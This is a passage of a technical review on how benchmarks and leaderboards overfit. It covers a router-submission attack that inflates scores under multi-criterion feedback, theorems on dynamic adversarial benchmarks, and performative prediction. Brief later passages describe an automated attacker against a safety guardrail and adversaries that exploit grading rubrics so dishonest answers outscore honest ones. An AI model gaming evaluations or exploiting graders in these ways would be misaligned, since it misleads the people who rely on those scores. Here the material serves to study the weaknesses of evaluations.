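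The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For a tolerance of 10 points, the paper's general bound on the number of stored profiles is 401 for one criterion and about 161,000 for two. With 10,000 submissions, the bound therefore guarantees no saving for two or more criteria, though the true capacity may be much lower. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler mechanism could preserve useful comparisons with a realistic number of items.

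An evaluator can reduce the frontier capacity by restricting the weightings. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the capacity is exactly 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋, because the record on each criterion can improve by γ at most ⌊1/γ⌋ times. For 16 criteria and a margin of 12.5 points, this gives 129, compared with at least 12,870 for arbitrary weightings. The capacity grows in proportion to d instead of exponentially, so the lower bound reaches √k only when the number of criteria is comparable to the number of submissions. However, a user who cares about a mixture of criteria can no longer ask which model is best for that mixture.

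### A simulated attack

Allouah and Duchi first tested the idea on 2,000 items with coin-toss labels, using up to 4,096 submissions. Each submission combined a random predictor with a profile that ranked first under a weighting chosen in advance, so the leaderboard showed how well the predictor happened to fit the holdout. The last submission used a majority vote of the predictors that had done better than chance. In a parallel run with a single ranking, the leaderboard showed only record-setting predictors, and the analyst took the majority vote of those.

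At the largest budget, the 90th percentile of the leaderboard's error was more than four times as high with changing weightings as with a single ranking. The error also grew with the number of criteria until, at 36, every random predictor could take the lead. The number 36 depends on the particular profiles used, since 16 criteria are also more than enough in the example above. The errors were small in absolute terms because the construction scales all chance effects down by a factor of 192, so no reply could be wrong by more than about half a point. A typical chance effect changed the displayed score by about 0.01 points, and the analyst could read it only because the leaderboard gave exact scores.

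### Router attacks on language-model benchmarks

The attacks on real benchmark data don't need specially constructed profiles. Allouah and Duchi ran the single-score attack from the previous section, and a version with feedback on several criteria, on archived results from 2024 and 2025 versions of HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. These language-model benchmarks have five to ten criteria each. They set some items aside for calibration and, in each of 250 trials, randomly divided the rest into a reused part and a held-out part about twice as large.

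1. On the calibration items, they selected two existing models that tend to fail on different items.
2. They generated thousands of random *routers*. A router sends each prompt to one of the two models, and here a coin toss made the choice. The archived results already contained both models' scores on every item, so scoring a router required no new model runs.
3. They submitted the same routers under two feedback rules, after first submitting the benchmark's original models. *Scalar feedback* reveals a router's average score only if it sets a new record. *Pareto feedback* reveals a router's full profile if the router is on the Pareto frontier of the submissions so far.
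4. With scalar feedback, the analyst kept the record-setting routers. With Pareto feedback, the analyst kept the visible routers that scored better than the midpoint between the two models, which is what a random router scores on average.
5. The final router sent each prompt to the model chosen by a majority of the kept routers.

Only the final router depends on the feedback. On new prompts, its choices are no better than coin tosses.

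The next table gives two measures of the damage. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published average on the reused items and the best average on the held-out items. The table shows its 90th percentile over the trials. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first against the original models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Submissions | Score gap, Pareto / scalar | False winners, Pareto / scalar | Random routers revealed per trial, Pareto / scalar |
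|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 32,768 | 6.36 / 3.86 points | 93.2% / 56.0% | 1,018 / 2.2 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 2,048 | 10.54 / 7.22 points | 88.4% / 76.0% | 529 / 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 32,768 | 4.62 / 2.00 points | 99.2% / 0.8% | 12,964 / 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 32,768 | 11.93 / 3.48 points | 100% / 61.2% | 1,787 / 1.8 |
| Average | | | 8.36 / 4.14 points | 95.2% / 48.5% | |

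The final routers never ranked first on the held-out items, so all their first places on the reused items were false. On HELM Capabilities with Pareto feedback, the final router's average rank against 68 original models was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

The last column explains much of the difference between the feedback rules. On HELM Lite, about 40% of the random routers appeared on the frontier because they did well enough on some combination of the ten criteria. In the same 250 trials, only two routers in total set a record for the average score, so the scalar analyst learned almost nothing. On the other three benchmarks, the scalar analyst had about two routers to combine. The false winners there probably came more from the luck of the best random router than from the vote.

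The score gaps also contain ordinary sampling error. LiveBench had only 204 reused items, and by Hoeffding's inequality the 95% margin for a single pass/fail score on that many items is 9.5 points. The difference between the feedback rules is more informative than either gap, because both gaps come from the same routers and the same division of items. That difference ranged from 2.5 points on HELM Capabilities to 8.5 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and its 95% interval excluded zero on all four benchmarks.

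A minimum margin helps less with Pareto feedback than with scalar feedback. When Allouah and Duchi required each revealed submission to lead by more than half a point under some weighting, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities fell only to 66.8%, compared with 8.4% for the scalar rule.

These results weaken Blum and Hardt's suggestion that heavy reuse does little harm because people respond only to clear improvements over the previous best. With many rankings, an analyst can respond only to such improvements and still learn from thousands of submissions. But ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and real models may not differ enough across criteria for many of them to lead a ranking. Allouah and Duchi claim only to have shown a vulnerability, and leave open how often it arises in ordinary model development. They suggest that finding out would require tracing which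 comparisons guided later models and checking whether the resulting gains persist on fresh samples.

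## Proofs about rounds of adversarial data collection

The proofs so far concern the accuracy of scores. Dynamic benchmarks are meant to improve models by training each new one partly on the errors of its predecessors. According to *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), this cycle "can be repeated endlessly to create stronger models and harder benchmarks". The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the design as a deliberate feedback loop in which each model influences the data that later models learn from. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) gave the first proofs about how far this loop can reduce error.

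### The path dynamic benchmark

The basic model is the *path dynamic benchmark*. Let D be the population and D₀ the distribution of cases in the original benchmark. Each round has three steps.

1. Developers train a model on the current distribution, which is D₀ in the first round.
2. Annotators find the cases in the population that this model gets wrong, called its *error set*.
3. Organizers mix D₀ with all the error sets collected so far, usually in equal parts. The mixture is the distribution for the next round.

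The third model, for example, trains on equal parts original data, errors of the first model and errors of the second. After the last round, all the models vote on each case, and the benchmark succeeds if the vote has a low error on the population.

The theory makes four optimistic assumptions. Training is an *approximate risk minimizer*, meaning that on any distribution it comes within a fixed ε of the lowest achievable error. (Here ε measures the quality of training, not a margin of error or a privacy loss.) Annotators find the whole error set and sample from it in the same proportions as the population. Some model in the developers' model class makes no errors. Finally, everyone works with complete distributions, so there is no sampling error or overfitting. Real benchmarks meet none of these assumptions. Shirali and colleagues point out that this makes their negative results more worrying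 and their positive results harder to apply.

If D₀ equals D, the first model already has an error of at most ε. The organizers want a much lower error because the remaining errors may be concentrated in a rare but important kind of case.

### Perfect training

With ε = 0, three rounds are enough to eliminate all errors. The second model trains on a mixture that contains every case the first got wrong, and since it makes no mistakes on its training distribution, it gets all of those cases right. The third model likewise gets right every case that either of the first two got wrong. No two models therefore err on the same case, so at least two of the three are always correct, and so is their majority vote.

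The guarantee applies only to the vote, so any single model can still be poor. The second model might even be worse than the first, as long as its errors are new. But the models' error sets don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most 100% of the population, and fewer than ten models in the sequence can have an error above 10%.

### Three rounds with approximate training

Approximate training allows some errors to recur. Suppose again that D₀ equals D. The first model's error is at most ε. The second model trains on equal parts original data and errors of the first model. Its average error over the two halves is at most ε, so its error on either half is at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, the third model's error is at most 3ε on each third of its training mixture.

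The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong. The first and second models are both wrong on at most ε · 2ε = 2ε² of the population, the first and third on at most ε · 3ε = 3ε², and the second and third on at most 2ε · 3ε = 6ε². The vote is therefore wrong on at most 11ε² of the population, so three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε².

For ε = 10%, the order of magnitude falls from 10% to 1%, but the published bound is 11%, no better than the guarantee for the first model. The bound is loose because it counts the same errors more than once. For instance, the second model can't have an error of 2ε on both halves of its data, because its average error would then be 2ε instead of ε. Summing the errors under these joint limits gives at most 6ε², or 6% in this example.

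Again, this guarantee applies only to the vote. Original data make up a third of the third model's training mixture, so under the assumptions, its population error can be as high as 30%. Developers who deploy the newest model and discard the others may end up with a worse model than the one they started with.

If the original benchmark D₀ differs from the population D, the bound gains a term of 8εΔ, where Δ is the largest difference between D₀ and D in how often any two models disagree. For ε = 1% and Δ = 10%, the first model may have an error of 11% on the population, while the vote after three rounds has an error of at most 0.91%. Collecting errors can help a great deal when the original benchmark underrepresents some kinds of cases, provided that annotators search the whole population.

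### Why more rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues prove that adding further rounds cannot guarantee an error of smaller order than ε². For any number of rounds (at least three) and any weights in the mixture and the vote, they construct a population and a sequence of models, all meeting the training requirement, for which the final error is at least ε²/8.

For ε = 10%, the construction can use a population of 800 equally likely items, with D₀ equal to D.

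1. Each of the first 20 models is wrong on item 1 and on 19 other items that no other model gets wrong. Its error on the population is 20/800, or 2.5%.
2. After each round, annotators collect the model's 20 errors. The next model gets 19 of them right and fails only on item 1, which makes up 5% of that error set. Its error on every part of the mixture is therefore at most 5%, well within the permitted 10%.
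3. From the 21st round on, training returns one of the first 20 models again. This model fails on the whole of its own error set. However, with 20 different error sets in the mixture, at least one has a weight of no more than 5%, and training returns the model that belongs to it. The model's errors on the rest of the mixture add at most another 5%, so the total stays within 10%.

After three rounds, the vote is wrong only on item 1, so its error is 1/800, or 0.125%. This error remains in all later rounds because every later model also gets item 1 wrong, and reweighting the votes does not change it.

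The annotators find item 1 in every round, but always along with 19 new errors, so its weight in the mixture is never large enough to force the model to learn it. The later rounds also show what Shirali and colleagues call a form of *catastrophic forgetting*. As the benchmark accumulates error sets, the weight of each one shrinks, until a model can repeat all of an old model's mistakes and still perform acceptably on the mixture.

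The main version of the theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to produce every possible labelling of 8/ε² items (800 here). Large neural networks can usually do this. A second version gives a similar bound for a very simple class of models, under an extra condition on D₀, so the failure isn't limited to flexible models.

### Simulated rounds on images and sentences

The construction uses the least helpful models that the training requirement allows. To see whether ordinary training produces similar sequences, Shirali and colleagues simulated path dynamic benchmarks on two existing datasets, CIFAR-10 and SNLI. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes. SNLI contains pairs of English sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

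The researchers first trained a base model on each dataset and kept only the items it classified correctly as the whole population, so a perfect model was certain to exist. In each round, they trained a new model of the same design from a new random start and identified all its errors automatically, without annotators. They then gave the misclassified items more weight in the next round. They ran 100 of these sequences of rounds on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI.

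On both datasets, the vote's error levelled off above zero. To find out why some runs ended worse than others, Shirali and colleagues measured how closely each run resembled their construction. For every pair of models, they took the items both got wrong and calculated the share that the overall vote also got wrong. In the construction, this share is 100% during the first 2/ε rounds, because the only shared error is the one the vote never corrects.

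| Dataset | Runs | Round of early measurement | Final round | Correlation of early resemblance with final error | Correlation of early error with final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 4 | 25 | 0.46 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| SNLI | 50 | 6 | 20 | 0.68 | −0.27 (not significant) |

After a few rounds, a run's resemblance to the construction therefore predicted its final error better than its error at that point did. This is evidence that the mechanism in the proof also occurs in ordinary training. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in final error between runs.

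The data don't fully support some of their other conclusions. On CIFAR-10, the spread of errors between runs stayed about the same from round to round, and they infer that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad. But runs could change rank without changing the spread, and the weak correlation between early and final error suggests that many did after round 4. They also write that the error stays above a limit however long the process runs, which 25 rounds can't establish. The networks were small, with about 40,000 adjustable parameters for images and 120,000 for sentences, so the level at which their error settled is little evidence of where it would settle for larger models.

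### Do dynamic benchmarks stall after three rounds?

The theorem shows that bad sequences exist, but Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out good ones with arbitrarily small error. In the example, the vote could reach an error of zero if training happened to learn item 1 in the second round. Their own summary is only that progress "can stall after a few rounds", which is weaker than the common reading that dynamic benchmarks stall after three rounds.

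The theorem allows for some improvement in the worst case after the third round. The vote of three is guaranteed to have an error below about 6ε², while the lower bound for longer sequences is ε²/8, about 48 times lower. More rounds might reduce the worst-case error within this range, but they can't guarantee a better order than ε².

The result also assumes that ε never changes. If a new training method reduced ε from 10% to 5%, the floor would fall from 0.125% to about 0.03%. Such changes will occur during a benchmark that runs for several years, so its models may keep improving for reasons unrelated to the collected errors. We therefore can't refute the theorem by pointing to steady progress on a real dynamic benchmark, or confirm it by pointing to a plateau.

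The paper's introduction overstates the result when it claims that after three rounds there is "provably no way to retain knowledge" of cases that earlier models got right. The proof shows only that the path design doesn't force training to retain that knowledge. Developers could still check each new model against every old error set separately and reject any model that fails one of them. The theorem doesn't apply to this requirement, which is stricter than a low average error on the mixture.

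No paper published between 2023 and 2026 seems to have extended or refuted these theorems, but some experiments with automated attackers are relevant. In *RvB* (2026), one AI system attacked a guardrail, a filter against harmful requests, and another improved the guardrail after each round. Over four rounds, the share of attacks it blocked rose from 0% to 45%. Later guardrails also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, with no sign of forgetting. This is compatible with the theorem, because forgetting in the construction begins only after 2/ε rounds, and a guardrail that still misses more than half of all attacks has many easy improvements left.

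*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) applied repeated rounds to rubrics, the written criteria by which a language model grades answers. An adversary searched for bad answers that a rubric scored above honest ones, and the system then added criteria to stop them. When the adversary attacked the repaired rubrics, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Further rounds of repair raised accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%. The honest answer scored higher on 0.1% of the affected tasks before the repairs and 33% after. One repair was not enough, but the experiment is too short to show where the gains would end.

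### Randomly labelled items

The results above assume that a perfect model exists. In practice, annotators disagree about some cases, and no model can predict which label such a case will receive. Shirali and colleagues represent this by assuming that a share δ of the population is labeled by coin toss, while the rest have a fixed correct label.

Every model is wrong on half of the random items, however well it is trained. Annotators who collect errors therefore gather many of these items and add them to the next training mixture. The next model can't learn them either, so they appear again in its error set. Real mistakes are rare as long as training works well.

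With δ = 10%, ε = 1% and D₀ = D, the first model is wrong on random items that make up 5% of the population, and its real mistakes make up at most another 1%, so at least five sixths of its error set is noise. The second training mixture is half original data and half errors, so random items make up at least 47% of it, up from 10% in the original data. Later models may make more real mistakes because the original data have less weight in training, but the same calculation still gives a share of random items of at least 55% in the third mixture and 48% in the eleventh.

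The theorem covers any δ larger than ε and any number of rounds up to a constant multiple of δ/ε. Over that range, random items make up at least a constant share of the mixture, however small δ is. Models then use much of their permitted error on a mixture that no longer represents the population, and may do unexpectedly badly on ordinary cases. Better training worsens the problem in one respect, because it leaves fewer real mistakes for annotators to find among the noise.

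The theorem assumes that disagreement is purely random. If annotators could recognise ambiguous items and remove them before mixing, the share of noise would be smaller, but they would risk discarding items that are difficult but not ambiguous.

### Nested rounds

Shirali and colleagues also looked for a design with a better guarantee. In their *hierarchical dynamic benchmark* of depth two, organizers treat a complete path of three rounds as a single training step.

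1. They run a three-round path on D₀ and take the majority vote of its models. Call this vote g₀.
2. Annotators collect the errors of g₀, and organizers mix them with D₀. A second three-round path starts from this mixture and produces the vote g₁.
3. Annotators collect the errors of g₁. A third path starts from a mixture of D₀ and the errors of both votes, and produces g₂.
4. The final prediction is the majority vote of g₀, g₁ and g₂.

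This design takes nine model fits. If D₀ is close enough to D, the final error is at most of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound of ε³/2, so the order can't be improved for this design.

The errors of g₀ make up about ε² of the population, and g₁ may repeat a share of about ε of them, which gives ε³. This can happen because the three models behind g₁ only have to achieve a low average error on their whole mixture. All three may fail on the same small share of g₀'s errors, and then their vote fails there too. A path turns ε into ε², and the outer vote repeats the procedure, but this would give ε⁴ only if g₁ had an error of order ε² on the errors of g₀.

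The table compares the designs when D₀ equals D. The upper bounds are the ones in the published proofs.

| Design | Model fits | Order of magnitude at ε = 10% | Upper bound at ε = 10% | Lower bound in the worst case at ε = 10% | Upper bound at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model on the original data | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Path, three rounds | 3 | 1% | 11% | 0.125% | 0.11% |
| Hierarchy of depth two | 9 | 0.1% | 54% | 0.05% | 0.054% |

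At ε = 10%, the upper bound for the hierarchy, 543ε³, is too large to be useful. Even at 1%, it is only about half the bound for a simple path, and the hierarchy needs three times as many model fits. The proofs guarantee that the hierarchy beats every possible path in the worst case only when 543ε³ is less than ε²/8, that is, when ε is below about 0.023%. The proven advantage of nesting therefore applies mainly when training is very accurate.

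The nine fits must also be done in sequence, because annotators who worked on several paths independently might find the same errors, and the votes would then share them. A third level would need 27 fits, but Shirali and colleagues knew of no experiment with human annotators that had gone beyond 20 rounds.

### Changing the model instead of the data

In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues consider a design that uses the collected errors to improve the model directly. Organizers keep a combined model, train a new model on the cases that the combined one handles badly, and add the new model to the combination with a suitable weight. This is close to *boosting*, a standard method for building an accurate model from weak ones.

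In one version of adversarial data collection, each update trains a new model on the cases that the current combined model gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin, then adds it to the combination. The combined model converges to a perfect one, but the bound on its error after t updates is proportional to the number of possible cases divided by t². For images or text, that number is far too large for the bound to be useful.

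The other version follows the boosting algorithm AdaBoost and gives every case in the population a weight that grows exponentially with how badly the combination gets it wrong. After t updates, the error is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2). At ε = 10%, this is below 1% after 15 updates and below 0.125%, the floor in the earlier example, after 21. A case that every model so far has got wrong, like item 1, keeps gaining weight until a new model must get it right to keep its weighted error within ε.

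The drawback is that organizers must calculate weights over the whole population, including the cases the model gets right, and draw samples accordingly. Annotators who only look for errors can't provide such samples. The difference from a path dynamic benchmark also matters in the theory of boosting. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) warns against reading the original boosting theorem as proof that a simple majority vote improves any collection of weak models. The theorem depends on how each model is trained in response to the ones before it.

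Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, offer a more practical way to keep old corrections. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group of cases, along with a model that does better on that group. If the improvement holds up on a holdout, the organizer patches the current model to use the new one for that group only. If the group makes up 10% of the population and the patch reduces its error from 30% to 10%, the overall error falls by 2 percentage points.

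Every patch must reduce the overall error by a minimum amount, which limits the number of patches. If the minimum is 1 percentage point, a model with an error of 10% can receive at most ten. When groups overlap, a new patch may increase the error on an earlier group, and the algorithm then reverts that group to the version with the lowest error on it. Apart from small statistical errors, this prevents the forgetting that path dynamic benchmarks allow. In the example with 800 items, a participant could submit a patch for item 1 alone, and the organizer would accept it if the minimum gain were low enough.

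The organizer reports only whether a patch passes, and few patches can pass, so there are few possible transcripts and the usual counting argument bounds overfitting. The theorem still requires about 690 million holdout items for 1,000 submissions, a minimum gain of 1 point and 95% confidence. The framework also depends on participants to find better models. When they stop finding any, the current model may be optimal, or the remaining improvements may be too hard to find.

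*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the method with 139 students in 45 teams, who predicted incomes from US census data. The shared model accepted 20 updates from eleven teams. Its final squared error on test data was 17,010.49, about 0.01% lower than the 17,012.32 of the best model built by a single team. This small gain is hard to attribute to pooling patches, because the shared model started from a fairly accurate model that the course staff had trained, while each team's own model started from little more than the average income.

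## Performative prediction as a model of tests that react to models

In a path dynamic benchmark, the data used to evaluate a model depend on earlier models. Models also affect the data they are evaluated on outside benchmarks. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A service that predicts light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it, which makes the forecast less accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges, and shows that the resulting model may not be the best one.

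### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's adjustable parameters. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. If predictions have no influence, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The *loss* ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's prediction on case z, and the *performative risk* is the average loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about:

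PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the distribution that this model produces, so retraining on the new data returns the same model.

A developer can check stability by retraining on data collected after deployment. Optimality is harder to check, because these data don't show how a different model would perform once people had reacted to it. In their survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point never give a reason to change the model, even though a better one may exist.

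### When repeated retraining converges

Suppose a developer deploys a model, collects data from the resulting distribution, fits the best model to them, deploys that one and continues in this way. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the models converge to a single stable point if

s < γ/β.

- The *sensitivity* s limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by a distance r in their parameters, their distributions differ by at most s·r. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
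- *Strong convexity* γ is a minimum upward curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. It ensures that each dataset has one best model and that a small change in the data can't move this model far.
- *Smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

If two models are a distance r apart, their datasets differ by at most s·r, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βs·r. With curvature γ, this moves the best model by at most (βs/γ)·r. If βs/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together, and both approach the same stable point.

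None of the conditions can be dropped. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is proportional to yθ, which is linear in θ, and the outcome y is a small positive multiple of θ. When θ is positive, retraining sets it to −1, the lowest permitted value. The outcome then becomes negative, so the next round sets θ to +1, the highest. Retraining keeps alternating between these two values however weakly y depends on θ.

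The theorem also assumes access to complete distributions. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require s to be below γ/(2β) and guarantee only that the models end up near the stable point. The required number of cases per round grows exponentially with the number of values that describe a case. With ten values, halving the allowed distance from the stable point multiplies the required number of cases by about a thousand.

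### A worked example

Let the model be a single number θ, used as the prediction for every case, and let the outcomes have mean 1 + eθ. If e is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as with the traffic forecast. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, so retraining gives

θ′ = 1 + eθ,

with a stable point at θ = 1/(1 − e). For squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence if e lies between −1 and 1. The table starts from θ = 0.

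| Reaction and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = −0.5, latest data only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| e = −1.2, latest data only | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.488 | 1.586 | 0.455 |
| e = −1.2, equal mix of all data so far | 1 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.448 | 0.451 | 0.455 |

With e = −0.5, the distance to the stable point halves in every round. With e = −1.2, it grows by 20% per round, with predictions alternating between too high and too low. A stable point still exists in this case, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

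The last row shows that including old data in retraining can restore convergence, because each new dataset then changes the model only a little. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

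### A stable model that is not optimal

If the spread of the outcomes doesn't depend on θ, the stable point in this example is also optimal. Perdomo and colleagues give another example in which the two differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and a yes/no event has probability

1/2 + (μ + eθ)X,

while the model predicts 1/2 + θX. Under squared loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − e) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2e). Take μ = 0.2 and e = 0.25. For cases with X = +1, the stable model predicts 76.7%, and the event occurs in 76.7% of them. The optimal model predicts 90%, and the event occurs in 80%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but they make the event easier to predict, and its performative risk is 0.170 compared with 0.179.

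Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the current data better, and *steering* means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to predict. In the example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the existing data from 0.179 to 0.197, but the data then shift in response to the new model, and the loss falls to 0.170.

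If the loss is strongly convex and doesn't depend too strongly on the data, all stable and optimal models lie close together. Perdomo and colleagues' bound on the distance between them is proportional to s/γ. However, a model with low risk may still not be what people want. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence the data, but that they are often undesirable.

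### How far a renewed test fits the framework

Few papers apply this theory to evaluation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss dynamic benchmarks briefly but prove no results about them. No published convergence theorem seems to treat a renewed test as a distribution map, so the comparison below is an inference from the definitions.

Let θ be the current best model and D(θ) the test that organizers build in response to it. One round of a dynamic benchmark is then one round of retraining. At a stable point, developers can't improve the model's score by training on the test that organizers built from its errors.

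However, the two settings have different goals. A bank makes or loses money on borrowers after they have reacted to its predictions, so performative risk is the right measure for it. A benchmark's organizers want low error on a fixed population, and the renewed test is only a means to that end. Suppose half of each new test comes from the population and half from the current model's errors. Reducing a model's population error from 10% to 1% then lowers its performative risk, which is its error on the test built from its own errors, only from 55% to 50.5%.

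Steering can also harm a benchmark. If annotators find some kinds of error more easily than others, a model whose errors are hard to find will face an easier test in the next round. Its performative risk falls, although it may be no better on the population.

In these examples, the population stays fixed and only the test reacts. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on the difference between sample and population performance when either or both react to the model. In the paper's worst case, the sample confirms the model's predictions while the population contradicts them. An error-seeking test has the opposite bias, since it makes the model look worse than it is.

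### Small changes that replace the whole error set

The convergence theorem requires similar models to produce similar distributions. A test built from a model's errors can violate this condition, and the problem gets worse as models improve. This is also an inference, not a published result.

Suppose a population has 1,000 equally likely items and training can produce only two models. Model A is wrong only on items 1 to 10, and model B only on items 11 to 20, so both are 99% accurate and they agree on 98% of the items. On the test built from A's errors, B has an error rate of 0.5% and A has one of 50.5%, so retraining selects B. On the test built from B's errors, the error rates are reversed, so retraining selects A. Retraining therefore alternates between the two models forever, and each switch appears to raise accuracy by 50 percentage points.

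If each model were wrong on one item instead of ten, the two would agree on 99.8% of the population, but switching models would still replace every collected error. The test's reaction would be ten times as strong relative to the difference between the models. The sensitivity therefore has no upper limit as accuracy approaches 100%, unless the new errors resemble the old ones. For example, if items 11 to 20 are near-copies of items 1 to 10, the earth mover's distance between the tests is small.

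Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example with the same behaviour. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. No stable point exists, and retraining makes θ alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

The other conditions don't fit benchmarks well either. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids some of these difficulties by making the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) measures sensitivity by comparing prediction errors on two of the distributions that models produce. Neither change helps with models A and B. Their predictions are nearly identical, but A gets every example collected from its own errors wrong and every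 example collected from B's errors right.

### Tests with a memory

In the basic framework, deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. A path dynamic benchmark breaks this rule because it keeps the data from earlier rounds. If developers submit the same model in the first two rounds, its errors make up half of the mixture after the first round and two thirds after the second.

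*Stateful* versions of the theory make the next distribution depend on both the deployed model and the current distribution. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Brown and colleagues (2022) introduced this extension and derived conditions under which retraining still converges.

Memory makes a test more stable, because each new error set is a smaller part of the mixture. In the example with models A and B, a test that accumulates errors would change less each round. But a test that has stopped changing may still contain errors that no model has learned to avoid. In Shirali and colleagues' construction, the mixture barely changes in later rounds, while an error of order ε² remains. A dynamic benchmark can therefore plateau because it averages over old rounds, even if many errors remain to be fixed.

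### Several developers at once

Most benchmarks have several competing developers. Suppose the squared-loss example has two developers, and the mean outcome is 1 + e(θ₁ + θ₂). If both start from 0 and retrain at the same time, each computes θ′ = 1 + 2eθ. With e = −0.6, a single developer would converge to 0.625, but two produce the diverging sequence in the second row of the table. If the outcome reacted to the average of the two models instead of their sum, adding the second developer would not change the sequence. A test that collects errors from every submission may therefore react more strongly than one that targets only the leader.

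Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey describes several general results of this kind. For example, Narang and colleagues (2023) show that when the data depend on the decisions of all competing learners, simultaneous retraining converges under suitable conditions on the loss.

On head-to-head leaderboards such as LMArena, a model's score depends on its opponents, so every new competitor changes the test. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this as a game in which developers divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and writing. Each developer wants a high win rate with little investment. Developers who are similarly good at turning investment into each capability can end up with similar models, but if their strengths differ, their models can remain different. In one example, two capabilities count equally, and each of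 two developers is four times as productive as the other in a different capability. Investing only in their own strengths is then an equilibrium.

Performance gaps close over time if developers who are behind improve in proportion to their gaps and further investment brings diminishing returns. Raman and colleagues compared this prediction with LMArena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. A developer that was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category improved by 4.8 points more with its next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Their checks suggest noise in the ratings doesn't fully explain the catch-up, but Raman and colleagues don't claim the leaderboard caused it.

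A test can stop distinguishing competitors when they converge. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) explains this for two-player zero-sum games. All equilibria of such a game have the same expected payoff, so models that play close to equilibrium get indistinguishable results, even if they differ in other abilities.

A model can also write the test, as in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), where one model writes a question and tries to refute another's answer. The answering model wins if no objection to its answer succeeds, and the round doesn't count if the question is badly posed. Training either model changes the conditions under which the other is judged, so both are learners in the multi-learner theory.

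### Developers who adapt to the test

People may also change their behaviour deliberately to get a better score. In *strategic classification*, for example, a bank publishes a rule for judging loan applicants, who then change their features to look more creditworthy. Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Here, the performative optimum is the rule that works best after applicants have responded to it.

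In the credit example, changing a feature by d costs an applicant d²/(2e), and the applicant's best response is to shift the feature by eθ in the favourable direction. Halving the cost doubles the shift, so the sensitivity e measures how easily people can adapt. The shift doesn't change the applicant's chance of repaying the loan.

Applying this to benchmarks reverses the roles used so far, with the organizers taking the bank's place and the developers taking the applicants'. The parameters θ describe the test, and D(θ) is the distribution of models that developers submit in response. The optimum is the test that measures models best after everyone has trained for it. Unlike the applicants, developers may improve the ability the test is meant to measure, so their response isn't necessarily harmful.

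Performative prediction is close to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The abstract of Hardt's book on benchmarks, on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website, cites the law as a warning against competitive pressure on statistical measurements. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as a mere repackaging of Goodhart's law. The framework also covers reactions that involve no gaming, such as a default caused by a higher interest rate.

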